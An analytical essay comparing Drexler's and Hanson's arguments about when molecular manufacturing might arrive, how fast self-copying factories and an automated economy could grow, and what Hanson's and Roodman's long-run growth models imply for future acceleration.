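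Hanson's test is weaker against Drexler's last point than Hanson allowed. Better printing presses never made novels better written, so nobody should expect effortless copying to do so. But many physical products are worse than their designers would like because the right material is too expensive to make. An engineer who wants a lighter car already knows what to do with a cheap material ten times as strong. A new way of making things could therefore bring one large, quick gain from designs that engineers already understand. The test is stronger against the idea that products would keep improving at that speed, because further gains would require new designs.

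The test is also not evidence against fast diffusion. A popular song can reach a hundred million listeners in a week even though songs are no better than they used to be, and Drexler's comparison with digital media was partly about how fast things can spread.

Hanson is right that the remaining dispute is about how abruptly molecular machinery will become capable. Drexler's arguments mostly start with capable machinery and show what would follow. His own technical picture gives Hanson some support, because he told Open Philanthropy that there is a continuous gradient between today's soft molecular devices and the hard factories of the future. People might still cross the last part of it very quickly once their tools help to build better tools, but given this gradient, Drexler has to show why they would.

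### Working through "one to three centuries"

Hanson's estimate is a simple extrapolation. If people have covered a share p of the distance in 27 years and keep the same pace, the time left is

27 × (1 − p) / p years.

If p is 30 per cent, the remaining time from 2013 is 63 years, and if p is 10 per cent, it is 243 years. Full molecular manufacturing would therefore arrive between 2076 and 2256. Hanson's phrase "one to three centuries" better fits the total time from 1986, which is 27/p, or 90 to 270 years, but he was plainly giving round numbers.

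The result is very sensitive to p when p is small. It also depends on the assumption of a steady pace, so the last column below shows the result if the pace doubles every 27 years instead.

| Share covered, 1986–2013 | Years left at a steady pace | Years left if the pace doubles every 27 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 513 | 92 |
| 10% | 243 | 66 |
| 20% | 108 | 43 |
| 30% | 63 | 30 |
| 50% | 27 | 16 |

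*Arithmetic only, counted from 2013.*

Acceleration shortens the longest estimates most. A fairly modest speed-up would reduce Hanson's range of 63 to 243 years to 30 to 66 years. His remark that he saw no acceleration therefore matters as much to the forecast as his figure for the share. One reader of his post thought one or two centuries reasonable if human researchers did all the work, but expected faster progress if machine intelligence took over much of it.

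The starting date matters here too. In 1960, the physicist Richard Feynman published an essay on arranging matter at the smallest scale, which Drexler reprinted in the 2006 edition. If the same 10 to 30 per cent had taken the 53 years since then, 124 to 477 years would remain.

A bigger problem is that nobody knows how to measure p. Hanson did not explain what counts as 10 per cent of the way, and a percentage is meaningful only if the total is known. One possible measure is the size of atomically precise structures, for which Drexler gave figures. If "hundreds" of atoms means 500 and "many millions" means 5 million, size grew by a factor of 10,000, or four powers of ten, in 27 years. A 10-kilogram object made of carbon contains about 5 × 10^26 atoms, which is another twenty powers of ten. By this measure the world had covered four of the twenty-four powers by 2013, or 17 per cent, and at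 the same rate the rest would take 135 years. Both numbers are within Hanson's ranges, even though they come from Drexler's preferred evidence.

But Drexler would reasonably deny that researchers need to get to 10 kilograms by this route. They need a machine good enough to start making better machines, which could then make large products. If such a machine had a billion atoms, it would be only 2.3 powers of ten away, and the trend would reach it in about 16 years, in 2029. So the same data give 16 years or 135, depending on which threshold the forecaster chooses.

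The trend also casts doubt on Hanson's remark about acceleration. In his Oxford Martin article, Drexler wrote that the largest such structures a century earlier had about a dozen atoms. It took most of the century to get from 12 atoms to 500, an increase of about 40 times, but over the next 27 years the number of atoms grew about 10,000 times.

Even so, 2029 is not a good forecast, because the number of atoms in a structure is a poor measure of what it can do. Many of the million-atom structures that Drexler had in mind are soft strands of DNA that fold themselves up in liquid, and folding them does not provide a tool that can place reactive molecules. A salt crystal has vastly more atoms in regular positions and is no more able to manufacture anything. A better measure would track abilities, such as how many different bonds a device can form under control, how often it makes a mistake and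 whether it can make any of its own parts.

### Drexler's forecasting record

The chapters on medicine in *Engines of Creation* are vague about timing. Drexler wrote that machines for repairing cells "will take years to develop", and he defended the hope of achieving long life "in the coming decades". The roboticist Hans Moravec, who reviewed the book when it was new, took Drexler's estimate to be under fifty years, which would mean by 2036, and agreed with it. People often say that the book predicted molecular assemblers within thirty years, or by 2016. That prediction has clearly failed, but it seems to be more specific than the one Drexler made in those chapters.

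Drexler was more specific at a US Senate hearing in 1992. Al Gore asked him what advances to expect by 2010 if the field received as much support as biotechnology had over the previous ten years. Drexler called this one of the hardest questions to answer, because he knew how to calculate the behaviour of molecular machinery but not the rate of progress of a research programme. He nevertheless said that major, large-scale applications in fifteen years "would not be surprising".

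According to a later reader, Drexler was one of seven futurists who made thirty-year forecasts in 1995, and his were the least accurate. He expected complete molecular assemblers by about now, along with the revival of people frozen after death and the copying of human minds into computers.

| Year | Forecast | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Long life through cell repair "in the coming decades" | Has not happened, but no date given |
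| 1992 | Large-scale applications in 15 years "would not be surprising", with strong funding | Did not happen by 2007; the funding did not come |
| 1995 | Complete assemblers in about 30 years | Wrong |
| 2006 | Great abilities "may arrive sooner than most would expect" | Too vague to check |
| 2015 | No nanofactories within ten years, though a focused effort might manage it | Right about the ten years; nobody made the effort |

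Drexler's statements became harder to prove wrong over time. *Unbounding the Future*, in the Foresight Institute's online text, already gives ten, fifty and a hundred years as possibilities and explains that the timing depends on what people choose to work on. This is more honest than a confident date, but anyone planning for the technology still needs some idea of how likely people are to choose to work on it.

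Drexler's record outside molecular manufacturing is better. Admirers point out that in 1986 he predicted a worldwide system of linked documents within about a decade, when very few people expected one. He was right about the date, though he noted in 2006 that the World Wide Web had arrived without a feature he considered crucial, a way for readers of a disputed document to find its best criticisms. One difference from molecular manufacturing, whose date he got badly wrong, is that engineers in 1986 already had computers and networks to link, while the machines needed for molecular manufacturing did not exist in any form.

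One of Drexler's arguments in *Engines of Creation* helps to explain why he was too optimistic. He dismissed the long history of failed attempts to extend life as "simply irrelevant" because nobody had ever tried to build cell repair machines. It is fair to reject a poor reference class, but he did not replace it with a better one, such as earlier proposals for machinery that depended on several inventions nobody had made yet.

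Drexler also argued that artificial intelligence would make the length of the research unimportant. Even if human researchers would need a million years to develop cell repair machines, he wrote, AI systems that worked a million times faster would need only one year. But thinking faster does not shorten an experiment that has to run for a week, and the date for cell repair would then depend on the date for AI, which is also unknown.

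### Why it has not arrived

Drexler blames politics. In the 2006 letter, he says that *Engines of Creation* made "nanotechnology" exciting, and that researchers who worked on particles and coatings adopted the word to attract money. Popular culture turned his assemblers into tiny robots that would get out of control and consume the world. By his account, the researchers could not deliver his technology and did not want the blame for the robots, so they dismissed both ideas. When the United States set up its multi-billion-dollar National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2001, its organisers spent nothing on molecular manufacturing. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, publicly called the idea impossible. Drexler replied in a published exchange in 2003 and thought that Smalley had refuted only the popular version.

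Drexler is an interested party, but *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a later profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, also finds relatively little investment in developing the technology. Still, politics cannot be the whole explanation. By Drexler's own account, the taboo was mostly American and lasted about a decade, while Europe and Asia had large programmes of their own. If the technology was fairly easy to develop, it is surprising that nobody there pursued it, or that Americans did not return to it after 2006.

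Some of his supporters give an economic explanation instead. Research on a first assembler might take ten or twenty years, longer than most private investors will wait. Its inventors might also gain little, because people would use the first machines to make better ones that competitors could also sell. Only a government could afford such a project, and they doubt that the US government can still organise anything like the wartime atomic bomb programme or the Moon landings.

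Collieries bought Newcomen's steam engine even though it wasted fuel, and their money supported the engineers who improved it. Molecular manufacturing has no obvious early customer like the collieries. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that early versions of his biomolecular printer would probably matter less than work in synthetic biology, which already has customers. But he suggested that the printer could let drug designers test new molecules much sooner, so drug design may be its best candidate for an early market.

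Other critics think the problem is the technology. George Whitesides, who chaired Harvard's chemistry department, objected that "assembler" was just a name for something nobody knew how to make. He compared the discussion to planning car production in a world without lathes, drill presses or welders. Drexler's chain of tools is meant to answer this objection by describing how to get the missing tools, but each step is itself a research problem.

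Physicists who have worked with single atoms raise more specific difficulties. One, who used a sharp-tipped microscope to image and move atoms in doctoral research, argues that atoms are too sticky and erratic for the kind of factory Drexler wants. A device that tries to pick up one atom may pick up a cluster. Even in a very good vacuum, stray gas settles on the machinery and slightly shifts the atoms being held, so they sometimes bond in the wrong place. Heat can also make a mechanism slip backwards.

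The last of these is the easiest to answer with a calculation. The chance that heat reverses a step is roughly

e^(−E/kT),

where E is the energy spent on the step and kT is the typical energy of random motion at that temperature. If E is 20 times kT, the chance is about 2 in a billion. A device that takes a million steps a second would then slip about once every eight minutes, which is far too often for a factory with a trillion devices. If E is 40 times kT, each device would slip about once in 7,000 years and the whole factory about four times a second. Designers could probably cope with that by making the factory detect failures and work around them, although the extra energy would add to the heat they have to remove. There is no similarly simple formula for stray gas or wrong bonds, and these could be serious enough to require a design much closer to living cells, which work in liquid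 and tolerate many errors.

Expert reviews have not settled whether molecular manufacturing is feasible. Drexler reports that the US National Research Council found in 2006 that error rates, speeds and efficiency "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence". The Council recommended funding experiments. In 2013 Drexler described its assessment as favourable, though it was more guarded than that. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) found little consensus about whether the technology is feasible, how to develop it, or when, if ever, it might arrive. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) still placed it in its early stages, with a literature dominated by older, speculative papers.

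Drexler's supporters can attribute the missed dates to neglect and his critics can attribute them to the chemistry, so the miss does little to show who is right. If neglect was the main cause, a well-funded programme should progress steadily through the stages he describes, beginning with the biomolecular printer. If the chemistry is the obstacle, such a programme would stall even with enough money and good management. The two causes can also reinforce each other, because funders avoid problems that look intractable.

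A forecast has to account for neglect, because a technology that needs fifteen years of determined work will arrive in fifteen years only if somebody starts now and keeps going. The Oxford Martin School's *Don’t count on nanotechnology to find the ‘fix’ for C02 emissions* (2014) reports that in January 2014 Drexler compared the state of molecular manufacturing with that of digital electronics in the 1950s. He meant that its potential was beyond what people could imagine. But computer makers in the 1950s already had working machines and paying customers, which molecular manufacturing lacked.

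## How fast factories can build more factories

How fast a technology can grow once it works depends partly on how long its machinery takes to produce more machinery. A cotton mill made only yarn, so other firms had to supply the bricks, engine and spinning machines for a new mill. Industry as a whole makes its own equipment, and Drexler's nanofactory would do the same within a single machine.

Hanson thinks industry's growth has always been limited by the supply of workers, not by how fast factories can build more factories. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* he writes that factories can usually double their capital (their stock of buildings and machines) in a few weeks to a few months. The number of workers grows far more slowly, and machines are little use without workers, so economies have had to grow mainly by innovation. In the early nineteenth century, Britain's population was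 growing faster than ever before, but at that rate it would still have taken more than 50 years to double. A technology that didn't need workers would escape this limit, although it might run into others.

### Working out a doubling time

Suppose a country has capital worth K and needs v of capital for each 1 of yearly output, so that it produces K/v a year. It puts a share s of its output into new capital, and a share d of its existing capital wears out each year. Its capital then grows at the rate

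g = s/v − d

and doubles in about 0.69/g years, because 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2.

Suppose a country's capital is worth three years of its output, the country invests 25 per cent of its output, and 5.5 per cent of its capital wears out each year. Its capital then grows by 2.8 per cent a year and doubles in about 25 years, a reasonable figure for a modern industrial economy. If the country reinvested all its output, its capital would double in 2.5 years. If, in addition, its capital were worth only one year's output, the doubling time would be about nine months.

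Countries reinvest much less than that, partly because people have to eat and partly because there would be nobody to run extra factories. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

The formula treats capital as if it were all one substance, but a factory cannot use spare steel in place of missing electricity. The mathematician John von Neumann dealt with this by asking how fast a whole set of industries could grow if they supplied one another. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) states the condition as

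A x ≥ ρ B x,

where x is how much of each process the economy runs, B x is the list of goods that go in and A x is the list that comes out. The fastest possible growth is the largest ρ for which some mix of processes satisfies this for every good. If a mix produces twice as much steel as it uses but only 1.1 times as much electricity, it can grow by only 10 per cent a round until it shifts effort into power stations.

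Small differences in doubling time have large effects because ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024.

| What is copied | Doubling time | Time to grow about a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial economy | about 25 years | 250 years |
| Machine shop, copied by a machinist | about 1 year | 10 years |
| Small automated machine shop | about 5 weeks | about 1 year |
| Nanofactory | under 10,000 seconds | under 28 hours |

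The nanofactory figure comes from a list of claims in Drexler's *Nanosystems*, which Open Philanthropy reproduces while saying it doesn't fully understand many of them. Freitas and Merkle, working from the same book, estimate that a one-kilogram desktop factory could copy itself in about an hour if it can make all its own parts. Both figures are calculations about machinery that nobody knows how to build, while the first row describes existing economies.

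### Copying a machine shop

The two middle rows come from *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, by the engineer Carl Feynman. People have often observed that a machine shop can make any part of itself, given steel, a machinist and enough time. Feynman estimated the time by subtracting the cost of the steel from the price of all the machines and treating the rest as wages. The result was about a year of one machinist's work, and a professional machinist he asked agreed. He calls this weak evidence.

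A year is the doubling time only if every new shop gets its own machinist. One machinist working alone would need about a thousand years to build a thousand shops. This is Hanson's point about workers on a small scale, and Carl Feynman's proposal is meant to remove the problem. His "Autofac" is a metal shed about a metre across that contains a 30-centimetre robot, a lathe, a milling machine and a dozen or so other tools, all about a fifth of normal size. An AI system in a distant data centre would run it. He reasons that machines five times smaller work about five times faster, that a robot which never rests does four times as much, and that its clumsiness would double the time:

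1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 of a year, or about five weeks.

Nobody has built an Autofac, and each of these factors is a guess. A commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, an essay that relies on the five-week figure, thought that copying an ordinary machine shop would take about five years, much of it spent on repetitive work such as making screws. If that is right and the same speed-ups apply, the Autofac would need six months to copy itself and five years to multiply a thousandfold.

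The Autofac also wouldn't make its own electronics, lubricants or grinding wheels. Carl Feynman puts these in a "starter pack" that weighs about a kilogram, and estimates from the make-up of the American economy that steel is about 92 per cent of the machine's input by weight. But measuring by weight overstates how much of the difficult work the Autofac would do, because, as one reader pointed out, steel parts are much easier to make than the contents of the pack.

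He imagines a thousand Autofacs on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic growing to a billion in two years, which is 20 doublings at five weeks each. In the last five weeks, suppliers would have to deliver half a billion starter packs. If suppliers could make only ten million packs a year, the Autofacs could build only ten million new Autofacs a year, however quickly each one could do its share of the work.

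### Automating the whole economy

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, calls rapid growth of this kind an industrial explosion. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a 2026 podcast with the researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, divides it into three stages:

- AI systems direct human workers, who do the physical work;
- robots and automated factories produce more robots and factories without human labour;
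- atomically precise manufacturing takes over.

In the first stage, the number of workers still limits output, though better instructions could make each worker more productive. The doubling time of industry becomes the doubling time of capital only when machines can also do the physical work.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, estimates how fast the number of robots might grow at first. If a robot replaced a worker who earned $50,000 a year, it might bring its owner at least $250,000 a year. At that return, the number of robots could double within months even if new robots were paid for only from the earnings of existing ones. Outside investors would add more money, so the paper treats this as a "soft lower bound" on growth and the speed of building robots as the real limit. The paper is more tentative about what better technology could do. Fruit flies,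 duckweed and some bacteria copy themselves in days or less, so if people could build useful robots that multiplied as fast as fruit flies, industry might expand at a similar pace. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week.

The biological comparison shows that physics allows complicated things to be copied quickly. It is weak evidence about factories, because factories have to make other goods as well as more factories, while flies only have to make more flies. Fast growth can also be brief, since duckweed that doubled every two days would soon fill its pond and stop growing.

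Estimates of how fast robots could multiply also leave out most of the economy. Binder assumes a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour. It would earn about $260,000 a year and pay for itself in six weeks. If its owner could keep buying robots at that price, their number would double in about a month. But that price depends on an existing robot factory and the mines, steelworks and power stations that supply it, all of which have to double as well.

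For his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder took US government tables for 2017 that record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, and added the buildings and machines each industry needs. He replaced all human labour with robots and computers but otherwise left production methods unchanged. He then calculated the fastest growth rate possible in von Neumann's model and made the assumptions less favourable one at a time.

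| Assumptions, each added to those above | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing, all output reinvested | 10 months |
| Owners have to pay for robots and computers | 11 months |
| Mining and energy need twice as much capital | 12 months |
| New plant takes time to build and install | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 26 months |

*Plants run around the clock, with stoppages for maintenance. Doubling times calculated from Binder's growth rates.*

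Forethought's 2025 essay *The Industrial Explosion*, by Davidson and Rose Hadshar, gave a similar figure of about a year for full automation, according to Binder. The third part of his series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, gives a central range of four to eight months if factories leave out offices, driver's cabs and other things only people need, and use the existing methods that need the least capital.

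These rates assume an economy already arranged for growth, which the American economy is not. Machinery makes up about 1 per cent of American output now, and would make up 17 per cent in the fastest-growing arrangement. Binder's second part, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, follows the change from one to the other and finds that energy output would take about four years to double the first time and about two years the second. So even with full automation and no new delays from politics or investors, growth in the first few years would be much slower than the headline figure.

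One of Binder's results supports Hanson's explanation of the past. If labour had been free, the American economy of 1947 could have copied its capital more than twice as fast as the economy of 2017. Between those years, manufacturers replaced workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but left more capital to reproduce. Post-war factories were therefore easier to copy than today's, yet the economy took decades to double because copying a factory did not provide the workers to run it.

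The calculation provides little evidence about whether full automation will happen. Someone who shared Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder on a discussion forum similarly argued that Binder's analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but hardly bears on how likely it is. Binder writes that anyone who forecasts slow growth is implicitly forecasting that full automation won't happen, and that such a forecast may be right.

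### Energy, materials and waiting

A billion Autofacs at 3 kilowatts each would use 3 terawatts, close to the world's present average output of electricity. Carl Feynman suggests that the Autofacs build windmills, but he has not worked out what tools they would need. In Binder's model, oil is the resource that runs short, because building an economy four times the present size would nearly exhaust it. If industry ran entirely on electricity from solar panels and batteries instead, its doubling time would rise from under 11 months to about 18 months, not counting construction delays. Binder allowed for only four hours of battery storage and agreed with a reader that this is not enough, so the doubling time would probably be longer.

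Binder estimates that, as the best deposits ran out, copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne. But mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even large increases in its cost barely change the growth rate.

Construction time is a harder limit, and it gets worse as machinery improves. Suppose capital would grow at a rate a if new plant worked immediately, but it takes L years to build. The plant that opens today was paid for out of output L years ago, when capital was smaller by a factor of e^(−gL). The growth rate therefore has to satisfy

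g = a × e^(−gL).

If a is 0.8 a year, capital doubles every 10 months without a delay and every 17 months with a one-year delay. Machinery ten times as productive would double in about a month without the delay and in five months with it. Most large factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla finished one in Shanghai in 168 days. Binder assumes that robot crews could work at least as fast as the best present projects. The average delay is about half the construction time, because builders install much of the material near the end. Even so, factories that take months to build cannot double in a few hours, so the nanofactory figure requires a machine that needs no building site.

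Some experts think that chips would be the hardest part to supply. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that extra spending may not speed up chipmaking, which is complicated and has very long lead times. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital needed for growth, and that manufacturers could order more capacity earlier. But he conceded that his tables might hide a bottleneck inside a larger industry. This is a weakness of the method, because an average over "electronics" cannot show that one kind of machine takes two years to make and that only one firm can make it.

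Economists call a more general version of this objection "weak links". If production needs many tasks, the slowest ones limit total output, so huge gains in the others add little. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use this idea to argue against explosive growth. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) reports that Jones and Tonetti expect output to be only 4 per cent higher by 2040.

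Binder answers that workers who lose their old tasks can take on the ones that remain. If people were still needed for one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before the economy ran short of workers. This is a good reply for tasks that most people can learn, such as sorting parts, but a poor one for tasks that need years of training or a particular person's permission. If machines still can't do the last tasks after those four doublings, growth falls back towards the growth rate of the workforce.

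### A self-sufficient factory against a trading economy

The limits above apply to a whole economy. People also dispute whether one small group with a factory that could make everything might outgrow the rest of the world. *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson, 1999) argues that this is very unlikely.

Hanson writes that cells and small tribes make most of what they need, and he suspects that people imagine future technology as similarly self-sufficient because human minds evolved in such tribes. But modern people are rich because places specialise and trade. Specialists who work near one another get better at their work, and the gains greatly exceed the cost of moving goods around the world. Hardly anyone wants to build self-sufficient settlements under the sea, though these would be easier to build than ones in space. Small isolated groups are becoming more capable, but so are groups that trade,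 which start far ahead.

Hanson also doubted that control over atoms would be enough to make a nanofactory self-sufficient. At the time, manufacturing took about 15 per cent of national output, and the buildings and machines for it took about 5 per cent. Molecular machinery alone could be expected to make only the buildings and machines cheap. To replace the rest, a single device would also have to handle quality control, waste and recovery from errors without human help, which Hanson thought would require much better artificial intelligence than anyone had. The Seasteading Institute quotes him as later saying that people generalise too much from the personal computer, and that there is "no general law of increasingly local production".

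*Total Nano Domination*, which Yudkowsky wrote during his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, considers the possibility that a factory could improve itself rapidly if it didn't depend on suppliers. Douglas Engelbart's team could improve its own software but still had to buy chips and electricity, so it could not speed up progress in either. A molecular factory that built its own solar cells and found its materials in the surroundings could use each improvement to make the next one without waiting for a supplier. Yudkowsky argues that someone in 1950 who received a modern computer probably couldn't use it to take over the world, because nobody could make more of them, but that a nanofactory with a library of designs might be enough.

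How much a head start is worth depends on the doubling time. If two groups have the same machinery and one begins earlier, its stock is larger by a factor of

2^(lead ÷ doubling time).

With a one-week lead over its rival, a group whose factories double every year would have about 1 per cent more factories. If they doubled every five weeks, it would have 15 per cent more. If they doubled every 10,000 seconds, there would be time for 60 doublings in the week, but the group would run out of energy or materials long before then. Hanson's picture of regions that grow together fits the first two cases well but would be much harder to defend in the third.

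However, Yudkowsky did not think that a one-week lead would be decisive. A country with a factory that could copy itself would still have to design weapons or some other means of control. He also pointed out that a machine might make 50, 90 or 99 per cent of itself and still need an expensive chip from outside. By the time one country's machines could build themselves from raw materials, its rivals' machines might be able to do so from prepared ingredients. He was willing to believe that development could be gradual, with no country gaining a sudden advantage, but thought that such a world would be less stable than the present one. Today a 50 per cent better battery doesn't affect anyone's army until a new factory is built to make it, whereas with nanofactories everywhere, a rival might have only minutes to respond.

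Hanson has the better argument about the early stages. A factory that buys cheap parts can grow faster than one that has to make them, so its owner has little reason to give up trade. Another comment on the same essay about Drexler makes this point about machine shops, which could already make most of their own equipment but seldom do, because the wider economy supplies it faster. Once the factory outgrows its suppliers, as the Autofacs would with their starter packs, making the missing parts becomes worthwhile even if inefficient. But by then outsiders have traded with the owner for a long time and have had plenty of opportunity to learn about the technology or buy it.

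### Copying a design and improving it

Binder's estimate assumes no research, but copying alone could still transform how people live. He reckons that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times the world's present physical output, which is between three and four doublings. At two years per doubling, that would take about seven years after the economy has adjusted, using only technology familiar to an engineer in 2017.

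Yudkowsky expected products to improve gradually, mainly because he thought design would remain difficult even after machines had solved manufacturing. Programmers control every bit in a computer and can copy a program for free, yet making programs do what people want takes an immense amount of work. Hanson's comparison with novels and software was also about the difficulty of design. Yudkowsky found Drexler's assumptions in *Nanosystems* suitably cautious except on debugging, where Drexler assumed that a broken part would fail immediately, visibly and without side effects.

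More factories speed up experiments that engineers can run side by side. A thousand factories can test a thousand alloys in the time one factory takes to test one. But more factories cannot speed up a series in which each test depends on the result of the last. If a new bearing needs ten rounds of redesign, each followed by a three-month wear test, the work takes two and a half years however many factories there are. In that time, machines that doubled every five weeks could double 26 times, turning one machine into 67 million, all built with the old bearing.

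Copying does produce some improvement, because manufacturers learn from making things. If each doubling of total production cut the cost of a machine by 20 per cent, ten doublings would cut it by almost 90 per cent, and a short doubling time would bring that saving sooner. But this assumes that people or AI systems can study each batch before the next one starts. If a fault takes a year to appear, a factory that doubles every five weeks will have doubled ten more times before anyone notices.

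## The same history read as a precedent for acceleration

Fully automated factories might allow the economy to double every year or two, which would be unlike anything in the past two centuries. A common reply to people who find that hard to believe is that someone in 1700 would have found the industrial revolution just as hard to believe. Some forecasters therefore cite the industrial revolution as a precedent for a large jump in growth, while others cite it for the 80-year lag for steam.

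The strength of the precedent depends on the longer history around it. *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, distinguishes the time before farming, the roughly 10,000 years after farming began, and the last 200 years or so. The last period is by far the shortest and has by far the fastest growth. Growth may have sped up continuously, which would make the industrial revolution an ordinary stretch of a rising curve. Or the economy may have passed through a few growth modes, long periods that each have a roughly steady growth rate, which would make the industrial revolution a rare event.

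### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, worked out the second possibility. He took the economist Brad De Long's series of world output and replaced its oldest figures, which left 54 estimates from two million BC to 2000. He then searched for the few steady growth rates that together best fit the series. He measured fit by the squared error in the logarithm of output, so a 10 per cent miss counts equally whether the economy is small or large.

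In the version he preferred, from a revision of May 2000, an old mode and a new one combine as

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a),

where x is the old mode's contribution, y is the new mode's, and a sets how abruptly one replaces the other. If a is 1, the two simply add up. A larger a makes the switch sharper, and an a close to zero makes it very gradual. The best fit was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which competed for the same land, and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry, which helped each other.

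| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed relative to the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 145 times |

*The mode before hunting is the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years.*

The last row looks odd because the world economy was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. He explained that the change from farming to industry was still under way, so actual growth was a mixture of the two rates.

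Hanson assumed that the next mode would be faster than industry by one of the same three ratios. Dividing 6.3 years by each ratio gives doubling times between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. To estimate when the next mode would arrive, he assumed that each mode multiplies output by a similar amount before the next takes over. This gave 1976 or 1996, which had already passed. When he counted the growth of the new mode's own contribution instead of total output, he got 2067 or 2075. He illustrated the result with a new mode that first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises that year's growth rate by 6 per cent. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before.

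Hanson called 1.3 to 2.3 weeks a "remarkably precise estimate", but the precision comes from only three ratios that happen to be close together. A fourth ratio would have at best an even chance of falling within the range of the first three. Also, one of the three compares an economy with the size of brains.

The estimate also depends heavily on the formula. When Hanson added up four steady growth rates, he got doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. This version fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent against 1.7, but it splits the industrial revolution into two smaller jumps, in which growth became about 15 times and then 4 times faster. If the next jump is like one of those, the new doubling time will be one year or four years. In a mailing-list announcement of June 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson had expected a doubling time between one month and four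 years. In the abstract of the final version, Hanson changed this to "days, not years", and added that the evidence only weakly suggests it.

Hanson also checked what his models would have forecast from data up to 1900. The model that summed four rates would have predicted that world output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred model would have predicted 22-fold, because it put the change to industry about 40 years too late. He concluded that such models estimate growth rates better than dates.

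He gave a reasonable explanation of where a new mode comes from. Many things grow faster than the economy, and nearly all of them slow down when they run into its limits, but very rarely one changes the economy so much that everything else speeds up to match. He suggested that the last such process was organised science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since about 1750, when the world economy still took around a century to double. Journals had doubled only about every 30 years before then, so someone counting them in 1750 would have found the wrong rate. By 1800 an observer could in principle have found the right rate, but would have had no way of knowing to count journals.

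### Roodman's single curve

David Roodman, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, notes that all the modes in Hanson's model were present from the start. In the equations, industry was already growing at its present rate two million years ago but was too small to notice. A quantity that doubles every 6.3 years halves 162 times when traced back from 2020 to the year 1000. Industrial output in the year 1000 would then have been far less than a trillionth of one person's income, so the early part of the industrial curve cannot describe anything real.

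Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted one process to the whole of history instead. Its core is

growth rate = s × y^B,

where y is the size of the world economy, s is a constant and B sets how strongly growth depends on size. If B is zero, growth is steady. From figures going back to 10,000 BC, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of the economy then raises its growth rate by 46 per cent, so the next doubling takes only 68 per cent as long. If one doubling takes 100 years, the following ones take 68, 47, 32 and so on. These times add up to a finite total of about 315 years, by which point the economy has doubled infinitely often.

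The equation is based on the reasoning that everyone can use the same idea at once, unlike a plough. A larger population has more inventors, their inventions raise output for all, and in a poor farming society higher output feeds a larger population. Steady growth is harder to explain than accelerating growth, and Roodman points out that economists usually get it by assuming that something, such as the number of workers, grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model.

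Nobody takes the curve's infinity literally. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population, and it became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth has since slowed, to about 1 per cent a year by 2020, because richer families had fewer children. Higher output therefore stopped leading to faster population growth, but machines that can do people's work might restore the feedback, since higher output could pay for more of them. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* explains that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour very effectively.

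Roodman wanted to know how likely the explosion was after allowing for chance. He added wear and tear to the model and a random shock at every moment, so that an epidemic might delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. Almost all of the possible histories still end in the explosion. When the model starts from the economy of 2019, the median date of the explosion is 2047, and the probability that it never happens is about 1 in 10^69. He takes this as a sign of the direction in which the economy is heading. Output might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse if growth destroys something it depends on.

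The probability of 1 in 10^69 holds only if the equation is right, and the chance that the equation is wrong is vastly greater. Recent growth gives some reason to think it is wrong. Without the shocks and the wear and tear, a curve with B at 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 has a growth rate of 6.5 per cent a year in 2019. Roodman notes that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is only 3.7 per cent a year. Hanson's preferred model also implies too much growth, about 2.7-fold over those years. Both models were fitted to thousands of years of acceleration that did not continue.

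In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a plainer essay for Open Philanthropy, Roodman answers that history contains other slowdowns, each of which ended in a burst of innovation. He accepts that the current slowdown may be different and says nobody can be sure.

### A break or part of a long curve

In Roodman's model, the industrial revolution looks fairly ordinary. He plotted world output against time on logarithmic axes, with time counted backwards from 2050. A straight line fits so well that the farming and industrial revolutions become "gentle undulations". AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) plotted output against doubling time and also found the revolution almost exactly on trend. However, AI Impacts calls its analysis very crude and takes no considered view.

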